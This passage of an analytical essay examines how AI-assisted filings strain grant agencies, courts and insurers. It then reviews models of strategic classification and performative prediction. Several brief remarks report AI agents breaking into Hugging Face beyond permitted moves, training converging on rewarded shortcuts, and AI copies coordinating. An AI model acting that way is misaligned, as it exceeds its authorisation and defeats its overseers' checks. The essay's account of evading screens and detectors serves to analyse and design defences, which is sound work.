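Even if all 180,000 extra claims came from people who were owed the money, the chance of a check would still fall to 0.5%, and cheating would become more attractive to everyone else.

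The more false claims someone files, the more likely the agency is to check at least one. For someone who files 100, the chance is 99% if the agency examines 5% of claims and 39% if it examines 0.5%. Finding one false claim exposes the other 99 only if the agency can tell that the same person filed them.

Some institutions have to review everything they receive. A court can't ignore a lawsuit just because it is busy, so when filings increase, it has to spend less time on each case or more money overall, rather than check a smaller share.

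### Research grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025), which funds much of the country's medical research, reported that AI tools had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 separate applications in a single round. Since 25 September 2025 the agency has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher, with exceptions for training and conference grants. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. If it discovers this after making an award, it can end the grant and refer the case for a misconduct inquiry.

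Applications have kept rising under the cap. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 round and more than 35,000 for January 2027, before the small-business deadlines. NIH had expected the cap to affect few people, because few averaged more than six applications a year. If 20,000 researchers file one application each and half of them then file a second, the total rises by 50% with nobody near the limit.

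There is little evidence that AI caused the overall rise. NIH has published no count of AI-written applications, and researchers had other reasons to apply more often. People who lose funding tend to apply again, and the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) shows that NIH made fewer awards in fiscal year 2025, fewer still in 2026, and took longer to make them.

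AI may well help applicants, though. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined confidential proposals from two large universities for 2023 to 2025. Among proposals by the same researcher, those that showed more AI involvement were more likely to win funding from the NIH, but not from the National Science Foundation. This doesn't prove that AI improved their chances, because researchers may have used AI most on proposals that were already strong.

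Reviewers have less time for each application. NIH committees used to discuss about half of applications and now discuss 30–35% in most meetings. For 35,000 applications, that is roughly 10,500 to 12,250 discussions instead of 17,500. NIH introduced the change after the government shutdown of late 2025 cancelled review meetings, then kept it because of the number of applications. Each application still gets written critiques from three reviewers, and NIH can still fund applications in the middle third without a discussion. Nobody has measured whether the committees now choose worse projects.

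### Lawsuits without lawyers

People without lawyers brought about 39,000 civil cases in US federal courts in fiscal year 2025, excluding prisoners' cases, compared with an average of 19,700 a year from 2015 to 2022. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, also found that the share of cases with at least one side unrepresented reached 16.8%, after staying near 11% for two decades. The increase has continued in New Jersey, where filings by people without lawyers were up more than 80% on 2024 in the first 11 months of 2026, the district's chief judge, Renée Marie Bumb, says in Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*.

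Several of Shah and Levy's findings suggest that AI caused the rise in filings, though they don't claim to have proved it. Filings rose most in areas such as civil rights, where writing the complaint is much of the work, and barely rose in patent law. They also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year since 2019. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints, so it doesn't measure how many people without lawyers used AI.

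Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that filings were already recovering from a pandemic dip in 2021, that household debt was rising, and that federal agencies stopped bringing many of the cases they used to bring for the public. It also questions the detector's accuracy, because the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite didn't include legal text. I find the point about federal agencies the strongest, because the largest jump came in 2025, as they withdrew. Debt explains less, because people who fall behind on payments mostly get sued, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell. The detector flagged one in 800 older complaints, which is a fair test of false alarms on legal text but not of how much AI writing it misses.

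Vermont is the clearest example of AI helping to create new cases. Filings by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in fiscal year 2024, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. Nearly all the growth came from immigrants asking a judge to make the government decide their long-delayed applications. Online guides recommended drafting the petition with Microsoft's Copilot and filing in Vermont because its court was considered fast. Choosing a court for its speed is a mild form of regulatory arbitrage, but the government owed the petitioners a decision.

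So far the courts have kept up. Cases take as long as they did before, but each one produces more docket entries (documents and events on the court's record). The average case with an unrepresented party produced 23.3 entries in its first 180 days in the second quarter of 2025, up from 16.9 before AI. Because the number of cases also grew, total entries per court rose by 158%. A judge in Washington state told Law360 that a litigant who once filed one or two motions can now file ten in 20 minutes. If she needs half an hour for each, those ten would take her five hours.

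Outcomes give some idea of how much of the increase is worthwhile. Among cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals by judges rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. That is roughly five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements. The mix of outcomes barely changed, so many more people are losing in court as well as getting something from it.

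*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) is less encouraging about complaints that look AI-written. Judges dismissed 61.1% of these, compared with 53.6% of similar complaints without signs of AI writing, even though the AI-flagged ones cited more law. But 79.4% of the flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in the data before, compared with 70.2% of the others, so this doesn't look like a few serial litigants using AI to harass people. A weak claim from someone who doesn't know the law isn't abuse, but it takes a judge just as long to read as an abusive one.

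Some litigants do abuse the system. California has added more than twice as many people to its list of vexatious litigants in 2026 as it did in 2022. Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes a Minnesota man who returned to court after a dismissal with a new complaint and 50 more documents, written with help from ChatGPT and Claude. The judge dismissed the case and ordered any further filings shredded.

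### Doctors' bills

An American doctor bills for an office visit with a code for how complex it was, and the notes have to support the code. AI scribes listen to the visit and draft the notes. HLTH (2026) describes an analysis of six large health systems that adopted AI scribes, which found that the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024.

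That analysis had no comparison group, and the rules for choosing the codes changed in 2021. A study at the University of California, San Francisco is better evidence because it compared doctors who used scribes with colleagues who didn't. Doctors with scribes billed 5.8% more work a week and saw 2.8% more patients, so they billed about 3% more per visit. The extra billing is worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. According to DHInsights, the study covered 1,565 doctors and 1.2 million visits, all at one institution. Doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the extra billing.

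Insurers and hospitals, which both have money at stake, disagree about the national effect. Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million* reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers linked $663 million of inpatient spending to AI coding tools and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending to more aggressive coding. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population. Ageing can't explain the UCSF result, since both groups of doctors worked in the same place at the same time.

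Higher bills may also be more accurate. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI enabled scribing*, the source of the six-system figures, suggests that doctors used to bill too little because their notes were incomplete or they feared being accused of fraud. For example, a doctor might have billed for a simple visit after doing 40 minutes of complex work.

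Insurers denied the same share of claims from both groups at UCSF. This is mildly reassuring, but an insurer that checks a bill against the notes can't detect anything the software added to them. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from Congress's auditors, warns that the accuracy of these tools may be hard to verify. Comparing a random sample of notes with recordings of the visits would distinguish honest from inflated billing, if patients agreed.

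Some insurers have instead started paying at a lower code than the doctor billed, according to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*. This is quick and needs no proof about any particular visit. But an insurer that cuts every high code by one level pays the correct amount to a doctor who inflates her codes by one level and too little to an honest doctor.

### Caps, fees and identity checks

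A cap is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge the quality of an application or who wrote it. NIH allows each lead researcher six applications a year, so ten colleagues who take turns leading can still submit 60. Universities limit this somewhat, since they handle their researchers' applications. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires researchers to certify that the ideas are their own and that AI did not substantially develop the application. A dishonest researcher can sign falsely, but the signature makes a later penalty easier to justify. Caps suit grants because few honest researchers need more than six applications a year, but a cap on lawsuits or refunds would turn away people with several genuine claims.

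Fees discourage filings that have little chance of success, whether a person or an AI writes them. Opening a federal case costs $405. A 1% chance of winning $20,000 is worth $200 on average, so filing isn't worthwhile, but a 5% chance is worth $1,000, so it is. The fee also stops people with good claims who don't have $405, so courts waive it for those who declare they can't pay. Cohen-Sasson found waivers in 35.9% of cases brought without a lawyer since ChatGPT's release, down from 42.3% before. The fee covers only the opening of a case, so later filings are free. A small charge for each motion after the first few would target repeated filings more precisely, though it could hurt an honest litigant whose opponent keeps filing motions that need a reply.

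Caps and lists of vexatious litigants work only if the institution knows who is filing. A banned litigant can file in a relative's name or in another state, much as the carbon fraudsters used other companies' VAT numbers. Stricter identity checks make this harder, but they deter some honest people, including those without current documents. The checks would also do little to reduce the extra lawsuits, since most of the AI-flagged complaints came from apparent newcomers.

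### Choosing what to check

An agency can also aim its checks at suspicious filings. Suppose 2,000 of 200,000 claims are false. A thousand random checks would find about 10 of them. If a risk score flags 10,000 claims that include half of the false ones, a thousand random checks among those would find about 100. The average false claim would again have a 5% chance of being caught, as it did before the number of claims grew, with no extra inspectors.

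Cheats can learn which features affect the score by submitting many slightly different claims, much as publishers work out Google's ranking signals from test pages. Any false claim that stays outside the 10,000 is then safe from inspection. The usual answer is to keep some checks random, but a few aren't enough. If the agency used 100 of its 1,000 checks on the other 190,000 claims, it would find about one false claim there every two years, too few to show that cheats had moved outside the 10,000.

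Inspectors can choose cases to audit more effectively when they rely on evidence that is hard to disguise. HCC Buddy reports that the growth in expensive inpatient codes in the Blue Cross data was concentrated in 10% of hospitals. A hospital can word each record carefully and still stand out in its totals. Some of those hospitals may treat sicker patients, so a high total justifies an audit but not a penalty.

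### A test of AI screening

When a company sues someone over a debt and gets no reply, a court can rule for the company by default. Defendants respond in less than 9% of California debt cases, so usually only the court checks the company's papers. Staff at the Los Angeles court handle as many as 30,000 requests for default rulings a year, with a few minutes for each.

*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 100 cases in which a California court had ruled for companies that buy old debts. In 37, the company should have had to correct its papers first. In four, the court should have awarded less, and in four it should have refused altogether, for example because the debt was too old. With only 100 cases, the true rate of judgments the court should have refused could be from about 1% to 10%.

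They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. For each legal requirement, it finds the relevant passages in the file, suggests whether the requirement is satisfied and quotes the evidence so that a person can check it. In a test, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant, with ten minutes for each case. Those who had it were on average 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement. On requirements that require a lot of searching, it cut errors by up to 53%.

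Part of the gain may come from the test's design, because the website marked any requirement a student hadn't reached as satisfied, which penalised slower reviewers. Students with ten minutes may also behave differently from court staff with three. If the time saving carried over, the same staff could review about 35% more cases. That would help a great deal with a modest rise in filings, but it wouldn't absorb a doubling like the one in lawsuits without lawyers. Worledge and colleagues expect debt buyers to file more as they adopt AI too.

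### When filers have the same screening tool

The requirements in the Los Angeles cases are public law, and anyone can pay to use a similar model, so a debt buyer could build much the same assistant and use it to check its papers before sending them. Nobody seems to have tested the effects, but they should be very different for honest and dishonest filers.

An honest company would find the missing statement or the wrong date and fix it. Many of the 37 faulty cases might have been corrected before they reached the court, leaving staff fewer to send back. Courts could encourage this by offering the check themselves. Daily Journal's *Can AI reduce the work it creates* proposes software that reports which requirements a filing meets, which it doesn't and which need a judge, with links to the record.

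A company without the evidence could use the same tool to find wording that hides the gap. If the screen misses 10% of false filings and the misses are independent, a company that privately tests 20 versions has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes. It then submits only that one. The real figure would be lower, because versions of one document tend to fail for the same reason, but it would still rise with each version tested. Once most filers do this, nearly everything passes and the court learns very little from a pass.

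Screens based on writing style are the easiest to beat. NIH plans to keep using software that detects AI text, and applicants can run a detector on their own drafts. Georgetown Law cites an experiment in which paraphrasing cut one detector's accuracy on AI text from 70.3% to 4.6%. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would also flag up to 350 honest applicants in a pool of 35,000.

A court can check facts that the filer doesn't control. The Los Angeles assistant reads only what the debt buyer supplies, so it can't tell whether a well-drafted account statement is true. The court could ask the original bank to confirm the balance in a random sample of cases. This would take longer, but the debt buyer couldn't change the bank's answer by redrafting its filing. Keeping the screen secret would also slow dishonest filers, but honest people need to know what a court requires. Limiting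 how often each filer can use the official tool doesn't help against a company with its own copy.

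## Mathematical models of gaming and updating

For more than a decade, computer scientists have modelled the kind of game a debt buyer plays when it redrafts its papers until they pass a private screen. Their models leave out the hearings, votes and appeals that cause much of the delay in real institutions, but they help show how much an institution gains by updating a measure sooner once people have learned to game it.

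### Setting a pass mark when people can fake points

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which decides whom to accept, and a Contestant. The Jury publishes its rule. Knowing the rule, the Contestant may then change some of the facts it depends on, at a cost that both players know. The Jury wants its decisions to match what the Contestant was like before the change. For example, children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could choose pupils partly by the number of books at home. Parents who learned this could buy books that nobody reads.

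Suppose an agency scores applicants from 0 to 100, and those with a true score of at least 50 deserve to pass. Passing is worth 1 to each applicant and each faked point costs 0.1, so applicants will fake up to 10 points. A pass mark of 50 then lets in everyone with a true score of 40 or more. The agency can correct for this by raising the mark to 60. Someone with a true score of 49 would need 11 faked points, which cost 1.1, and so gives up, while anyone with a true score of 50 or more can pass at a cost of at most 1. The decisions are the same as with a mark of 50 if nobody could fake. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, a rule-maker can get close to the best possible result with a single shifted cut-off like this one.

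Now suppose AI tools cut the cost of a faked point to 0.02. People will then fake up to 50 points, so the old mark of 60 lets in anyone with a true score of 10 or more. The robust mark rises to 100.

The decisions are still correct, but applicants who deserve to pass now spend more on faking. Although faking has become five times cheaper, the mark has risen from 60 to 100, so someone with a true score of 55 spends 0.9 instead of 0.5. Someone with a true score of 80 used to spend nothing and now spends 0.4, or fails if she refuses to fake. If the true scores of deserving applicants are spread evenly between 50 and 100, their average cost rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

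Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They prove that it rises whenever an institution makes its decisions more accurate than they would be under the mark that ignores faking. An institution can also correct only partly for faking. When a faked point costs 0.1, a mark of 55 lets in some people with true scores between 45 and 50, but the average cost to deserving applicants is only a quarter of what it is at a mark of 60. Milli and colleagues argue that an institution should usually choose a compromise like this, because the most accurate mark also places the largest burden on the people being judged.

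In the example, 100 is both the robust mark and the top of the scale. If the cost falls further, to 0.0125, people can fake 80 points, so everyone with a true score of 20 or more can pass even at a mark of 100. Reviewing the mark every hour instead of every year would not help the agency, because it has no better mark to choose.

Unequal access to AI can cause the same failure earlier. Suppose half the applicants can fake points for 0.02 each and the other half for 0.1 each. If the pass mark is 60, people with the tools pass with true scores as low as 10. If it is 100, people without them need a true score of 90. No single pass mark treats both groups correctly. Milli and colleagues find more generally that the burden can fall hardest on disadvantaged groups, and that the difference between groups grows as the institution becomes more accurate.

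### Measuring things that are harder to fake

An institution can also change what it measures. Hardt and colleagues tried this on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They estimated how hard it would be for a spammer to change each feature of a review. Removing a web link is hard because the spam needs the link to make money, while changing the number of words is easy. Their filter weights each feature in proportion to this difficulty, so the number of words counts a tenth as much as the number of followers.

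The filter made fewer mistakes than a standard one even when spammers changed their reviews only slightly. But its weights ignore how well each feature predicts spam, which discards a lot of information. A mixture of the two filters was often more accurate than either alone.

AI makes some features much easier to produce than others. Fluent text now takes almost no effort, but AI does less to help a new website earn links from well-known ones. On this reasoning, a rule-maker should move weight from the text to the links, and give the most weight to facts the applicant can't change, such as a balance that the original bank confirms. This works only while some useful feature remains hard to fake.

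*Strategic classification* usually treats faking as a matter of effort alone. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adds the risk of an audit. In the pass-mark example, suppose audits impose an expected penalty of 0.5 on anyone who fakes at all. At 0.02 a point, it is then worth faking at most 25 points, so the robust mark falls from 100 to 75. Deserving people with true scores of 75 or more no longer have to fake. Those between 50 and 75 are no better off, because the effort they save equals the expected penalty. Someone with a true score of 60 loses 0.8 either way.

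### When a rule changes its own data

An institution that doesn't know how hard faking is can still revise its rule each year using the latest results. But people produced those results in response to the old rule. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this loop in *Performative Prediction*. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

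They call a rule stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule back. They prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable rule if ε is smaller than γ/β. The three symbols describe how strongly people react and how the rule-maker measures error:

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data. It limits how far the data move, on average, when the rule moves by one unit.
- β (beta) limits how quickly the slope of the error changes when the rule or the data change.
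- γ (gamma) is the least amount by which the error curves upwards around its lowest point. When γ is large, one rule is clearly best, and a small change in the data doesn't move it far.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, the distance shrinks every time.

Suppose an agency sets each year's pass mark at last year's average score. In effect, it is predicting this year's average. If it measures its error as half the squared difference between the mark and the average, β and γ both equal 1, so retraining settles if ε is below 1. In both of the following cases, applicants average 52 when the mark is 50. In the first, their average rises by a quarter of a point for each extra point on the mark (ε = 0.25). In the second, it rises by one and a quarter points (ε = 1.25), perhaps because everyone expects rivals to pad their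 scores too.

| Number of updates | Mark if ε = 0.25 | Mark if ε = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 52.6 | 57.6 |
| 5 | 52.7 | 66.4 |
| 7 | 52.7 | 80.1 |
| 9 | 52.7 | 101.6 |

The mark settles at about 52.7 with the weaker reaction, but passes the top of the scale at the ninth update with the stronger one. If the agency updated monthly and applicants kept up, the mark would pass the top of the scale in nine months instead of nine years.

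Easier gaming can move a measure from one column to the other. In the formula Perdomo and colleagues used to test their theory on a simulated lender, dividing the cost of changing one's features by five multiplies ε by five, for example from 0.25 to 1.25. Easier gaming also slows convergence well before convergence fails. Cutting the distance to the stable rule by 99% takes four updates at ε = 0.25 and 44 at ε = 0.9.

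The simulation used credit records of 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when ε was large. A more gradual form of retraining settled in some cases where the theory gave no guarantee, so failing the condition is a warning, but not proof, that retraining will never settle.

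Retraining can also cycle endlessly. For example, a filter might always block whichever of two tricks was more common last month, while spammers always switch to the other. Perdomo and colleagues give a simplified version in which a rule-maker guesses a number between 0 and 1, and the true answer is 0 if the guess is at least a half and 1 otherwise. A rule-maker who retrains alternates between 1 and 0 forever and is as wrong as possible every time. One who ignores the new data and always guesses a half has a quarter of the squared error.

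### Why a stable rule can be a bad one

Stability means only that a rule fits the data it produces. For example, 70% of a group of borrowers might default if the bank forecast 50%, and each extra 10 points on the forecast might raise the default rate by 2 points because the bank charges more. A forecast of 75% is then stable, since 75% of the group default. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, so the bank has no reason to change it, even though it caused some of the defaults.

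Forecasting 83% would give the bank a slightly lower average squared error than the stable forecast. About 77% of the group would then default, and the outcome is easier to predict when more people default. The numbers come from a coin-tossing example in *Performative Prediction*, recast here as lending. When people react only weakly, the stable rule is close to the one with the least error. But if the error measure ignores harm to borrowers, neither rule is necessarily good for them.

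### Who adapts faster

In both models so far, people fully respond to each rule before the next one arrives. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) let both sides learn over time and at different speeds.

Suppose an email provider keeps the same spam filter for many months. Spammers have time to find the message that best evades it, so the provider has to choose a filter that will still work after they adapt. The provider moves first, like the Jury, and the spammers respond.

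Now suppose the provider retrains its filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week. A message that gets past the current filter will stop working almost immediately, so spammers do better by choosing the message that will get the most clicks after the filter has reacted to it. The spammers now move first, and the provider follows. Zrnic and colleagues give a real example from ride-hailing, in which drivers logged off together so that the pricing software would detect a shortage, then logged back on once fares had risen.

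A rule-maker that updates much more slowly than the gamers can provably reach the rule that works best for it when it moves first. It tries small variations, leaves each in place long enough for the gamers to respond, and shifts towards the ones that worked better. A rule-maker that updates much faster than the gamers retrains on the latest data, and the outcome approaches the best one the gamers can get by moving first.

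In one standard setting, linear regression, both sides prefer this, even though it sounds like a defeat for the fast rule-maker. Suppose a rule-maker predicts people's quality by multiplying their score by a weight. People want high predictions and can pad their scores by up to 2 units. The more they pad, the less quality each unit of score represents, so the rule-maker's best weight falls. The table uses the paper's formulas and leaves out the unavoidable error.

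| Padding | Rule-maker's best weight | What padding adds to a prediction | Rule-maker's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

If the rule-maker is slow, the weight won't change for a long time, so everyone pads by the full 2 units. The rule-maker expects this and sets the weight at 0.2. If the rule-maker is fast, people know that more padding will soon lower the weight, so they stop at 1 unit. They gain 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the rule-maker's error falls from 0.40 to 0.25. If people can't pad by more than 1 unit, the rule-maker's speed makes no difference.

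The gamers in this model act as a group, and the outcome depends on it. If the weight is 0.5 and one person among thousands pads by 2 units instead of 1, the weight hardly moves and she gains 1 instead of 0.5. If everyone reasons this way, they all pad by 2 units, the weight falls to 0.2, and both sides end up where they would have been with a slow rule-maker. The drivers got their higher fares because they logged off together. Copies of one AI model might find such restraint easier than strangers do, because they tend to reason alike and can share messages, but this is speculation.

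The linear example also lets the rule-maker change only the weight. When everyone pads by the same amount, subtracting that amount from every score would remove the error at either speed. Zrnic and colleagues' result for logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no decisions, avoids this problem because only the people who should get a "no" fake their features. Both sides again do at least as well when the gamers lead as when the rule-maker does. In simulations, both did strictly better with the gamers leading when people could fake a lot and at least half of them deserved a "no". When 90% deserved a "yes", who led made no difference in the long run.

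A rule-maker's speed matters only relative to the gamers' speed. If spammers use AI agents to rewrite their emails every few minutes, an email provider that retrains its filter every two hours becomes the slower side. It then has to choose a filter that will survive the spammers' best response, and the easier gaming is, the greater the burden such a filter puts on honest senders.

### What the models assume

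Hardt and colleagues deliberately gave their spam filter a wrong estimate of the spammers' costs, and it still beat the standard filter over a range of errors. But AI can change costs by more than a modest error. Suppose the cost of a faked point starts at 0.1 and halves every year. The robust mark starts at 60 and rises to 70 after one year, 90 after two and 130 after three. Frequent updating helps for the first two years because the agency can raise the mark as the cost falls. By the third year, no mark on the scale is high enough.

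In each model, people choose from a fixed set of changes that the rule-maker could have listed in advance. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a rule produces the same data whenever an institution uses it. A newly invented exploit breaks this assumption, since an unchanged rule that worked in March can fail in April. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, points out that performative prediction assumes people's responses are smooth instead of modelling what they want. The response to an exploit that suddenly makes a large change effortless is far from smooth.

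Zrnic and colleagues prove their main results for the limit in which one side updates far more often than the other. Their simulations ran for 50,000 rounds, with the faster side updating 100 or 200 times in each, whereas a legislature might complete one round a year. Under their guarantee for a slow rule-maker, halving its average excess error can take 16 times as many rule changes. They also hold the gamers' speed fixed, and acknowledge that gamers who can choose their speed might compete with the rule-maker over who leads.

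Even with full information, an institution may lack the computing power to find a good rule. Hardt and colleagues show that for some costs of gaming, no efficient method gets close to the best rule unless the computer science conjecture that P and NP differ is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this, under a similar conjecture, to rules that are only locally best, meaning that no small change improves them. These results concern the hardest cases, and many practical rules are easier to find.

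### Language models as the gamers

The theory assumes that people optimise carefully, but more and more of them ask a chatbot for advice instead. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested whether the theory still describes people who do this. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings and asked three OpenAI models, without showing them the decision rule, how each person should divide effort among features such as education, income or debt. The table compares the average rise in score from the models' advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the rise for someone who follows the theory.

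| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |
| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

GPT-5 did better than the theory in hiring and law school. This is possible because the theoretical person stops when more effort isn't worthwhile, while the models sometimes recommended going further. In public assistance, all three models put most of the effort into lowering the applicant's income, as in the theory.

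In the loan setting, the theory's strategy was to put most effort into the number of property loans, which the rule happened to reward. The models gave more ordinary advice, such as reducing debt. GPT-5's advice barely raised loan scores, but by one of the study's two measures it improved people's real ability to repay more than the theory's strategy did (0.092 against 0.025). The models did well where a rule rewarded what a sensible person would expect, but they missed the quirk in this rule, which was hidden from them.

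Secrecy therefore seems to have protected the loan rule against a single round of advice. Hardt and colleagues warn that it is not a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from decisions. An agent that could submit hundreds of test applications might have found the property-loan quirk quickly.

Xie and colleagues did not test a race between gaming and updating. Their simulation had one round, the rule never changed, and the simulated people did exactly what the models recommended. The models also had to choose from a fixed list of features, so they could not invent anything. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 had no such list, and they broke into Hugging Face, which no designer of a simulation like this would have included as a permitted move.

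### Which earlier cases fit

AI-text detectors come closest to the case where a pass mark stops working, because paraphrasing takes almost no effort and can get most AI text past them. A stricter threshold would catch more of the paraphrased text but also flag more honest writers.

Tax shelters fit the cost part of the model. Son of BOSS buyers paid roughly 21 cents in fees for each dollar of tax saved. To make the shelter unprofitable, a government that couldn't tell real losses from invented ones would have had to cut the tax relief on every loss to below 21% of its normal value. People with genuine losses would have borne most of that cost. The IRS could avoid this because courts could tell the difference, although they took years.

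Google Search resembles performative prediction, because publishers write pages to suit the ranking and Google revises the ranking in response. Spam fell after updates and slowly recovered between them, as expected when people have time to adapt to a rule.

Reinforcement learning fits more exactly, since the model's own attempts become its next training data. Perdomo and colleagues mention it as a possible application. Once nearly every attempt uses a rewarded shortcut, further training on the same scores changes almost nothing, so the outcome is stable but useless.

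Spoofing is the clearest case of gamers who lead a faster opponent. The spoofer places fake orders because she knows how trading programs will react within milliseconds, and those reactions lose money for the programs' owners. The finding that both sides can prefer the gamers to lead doesn't carry over to spoofing, because the spoofer wants a fast response, whereas in the linear example a fast response makes padding less rewarding.

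None of the models fits software flaws well. A flaw stays open until somebody patches it, and there is no threshold to raise in the meantime, so the arithmetic of first finds and backlogs describes flaws better. The models also fit the missing traders in the carbon market poorly. Those traders moved to countries that hadn't yet changed their tax rules, whereas each model has only one rule-maker, and they had no score to inflate.
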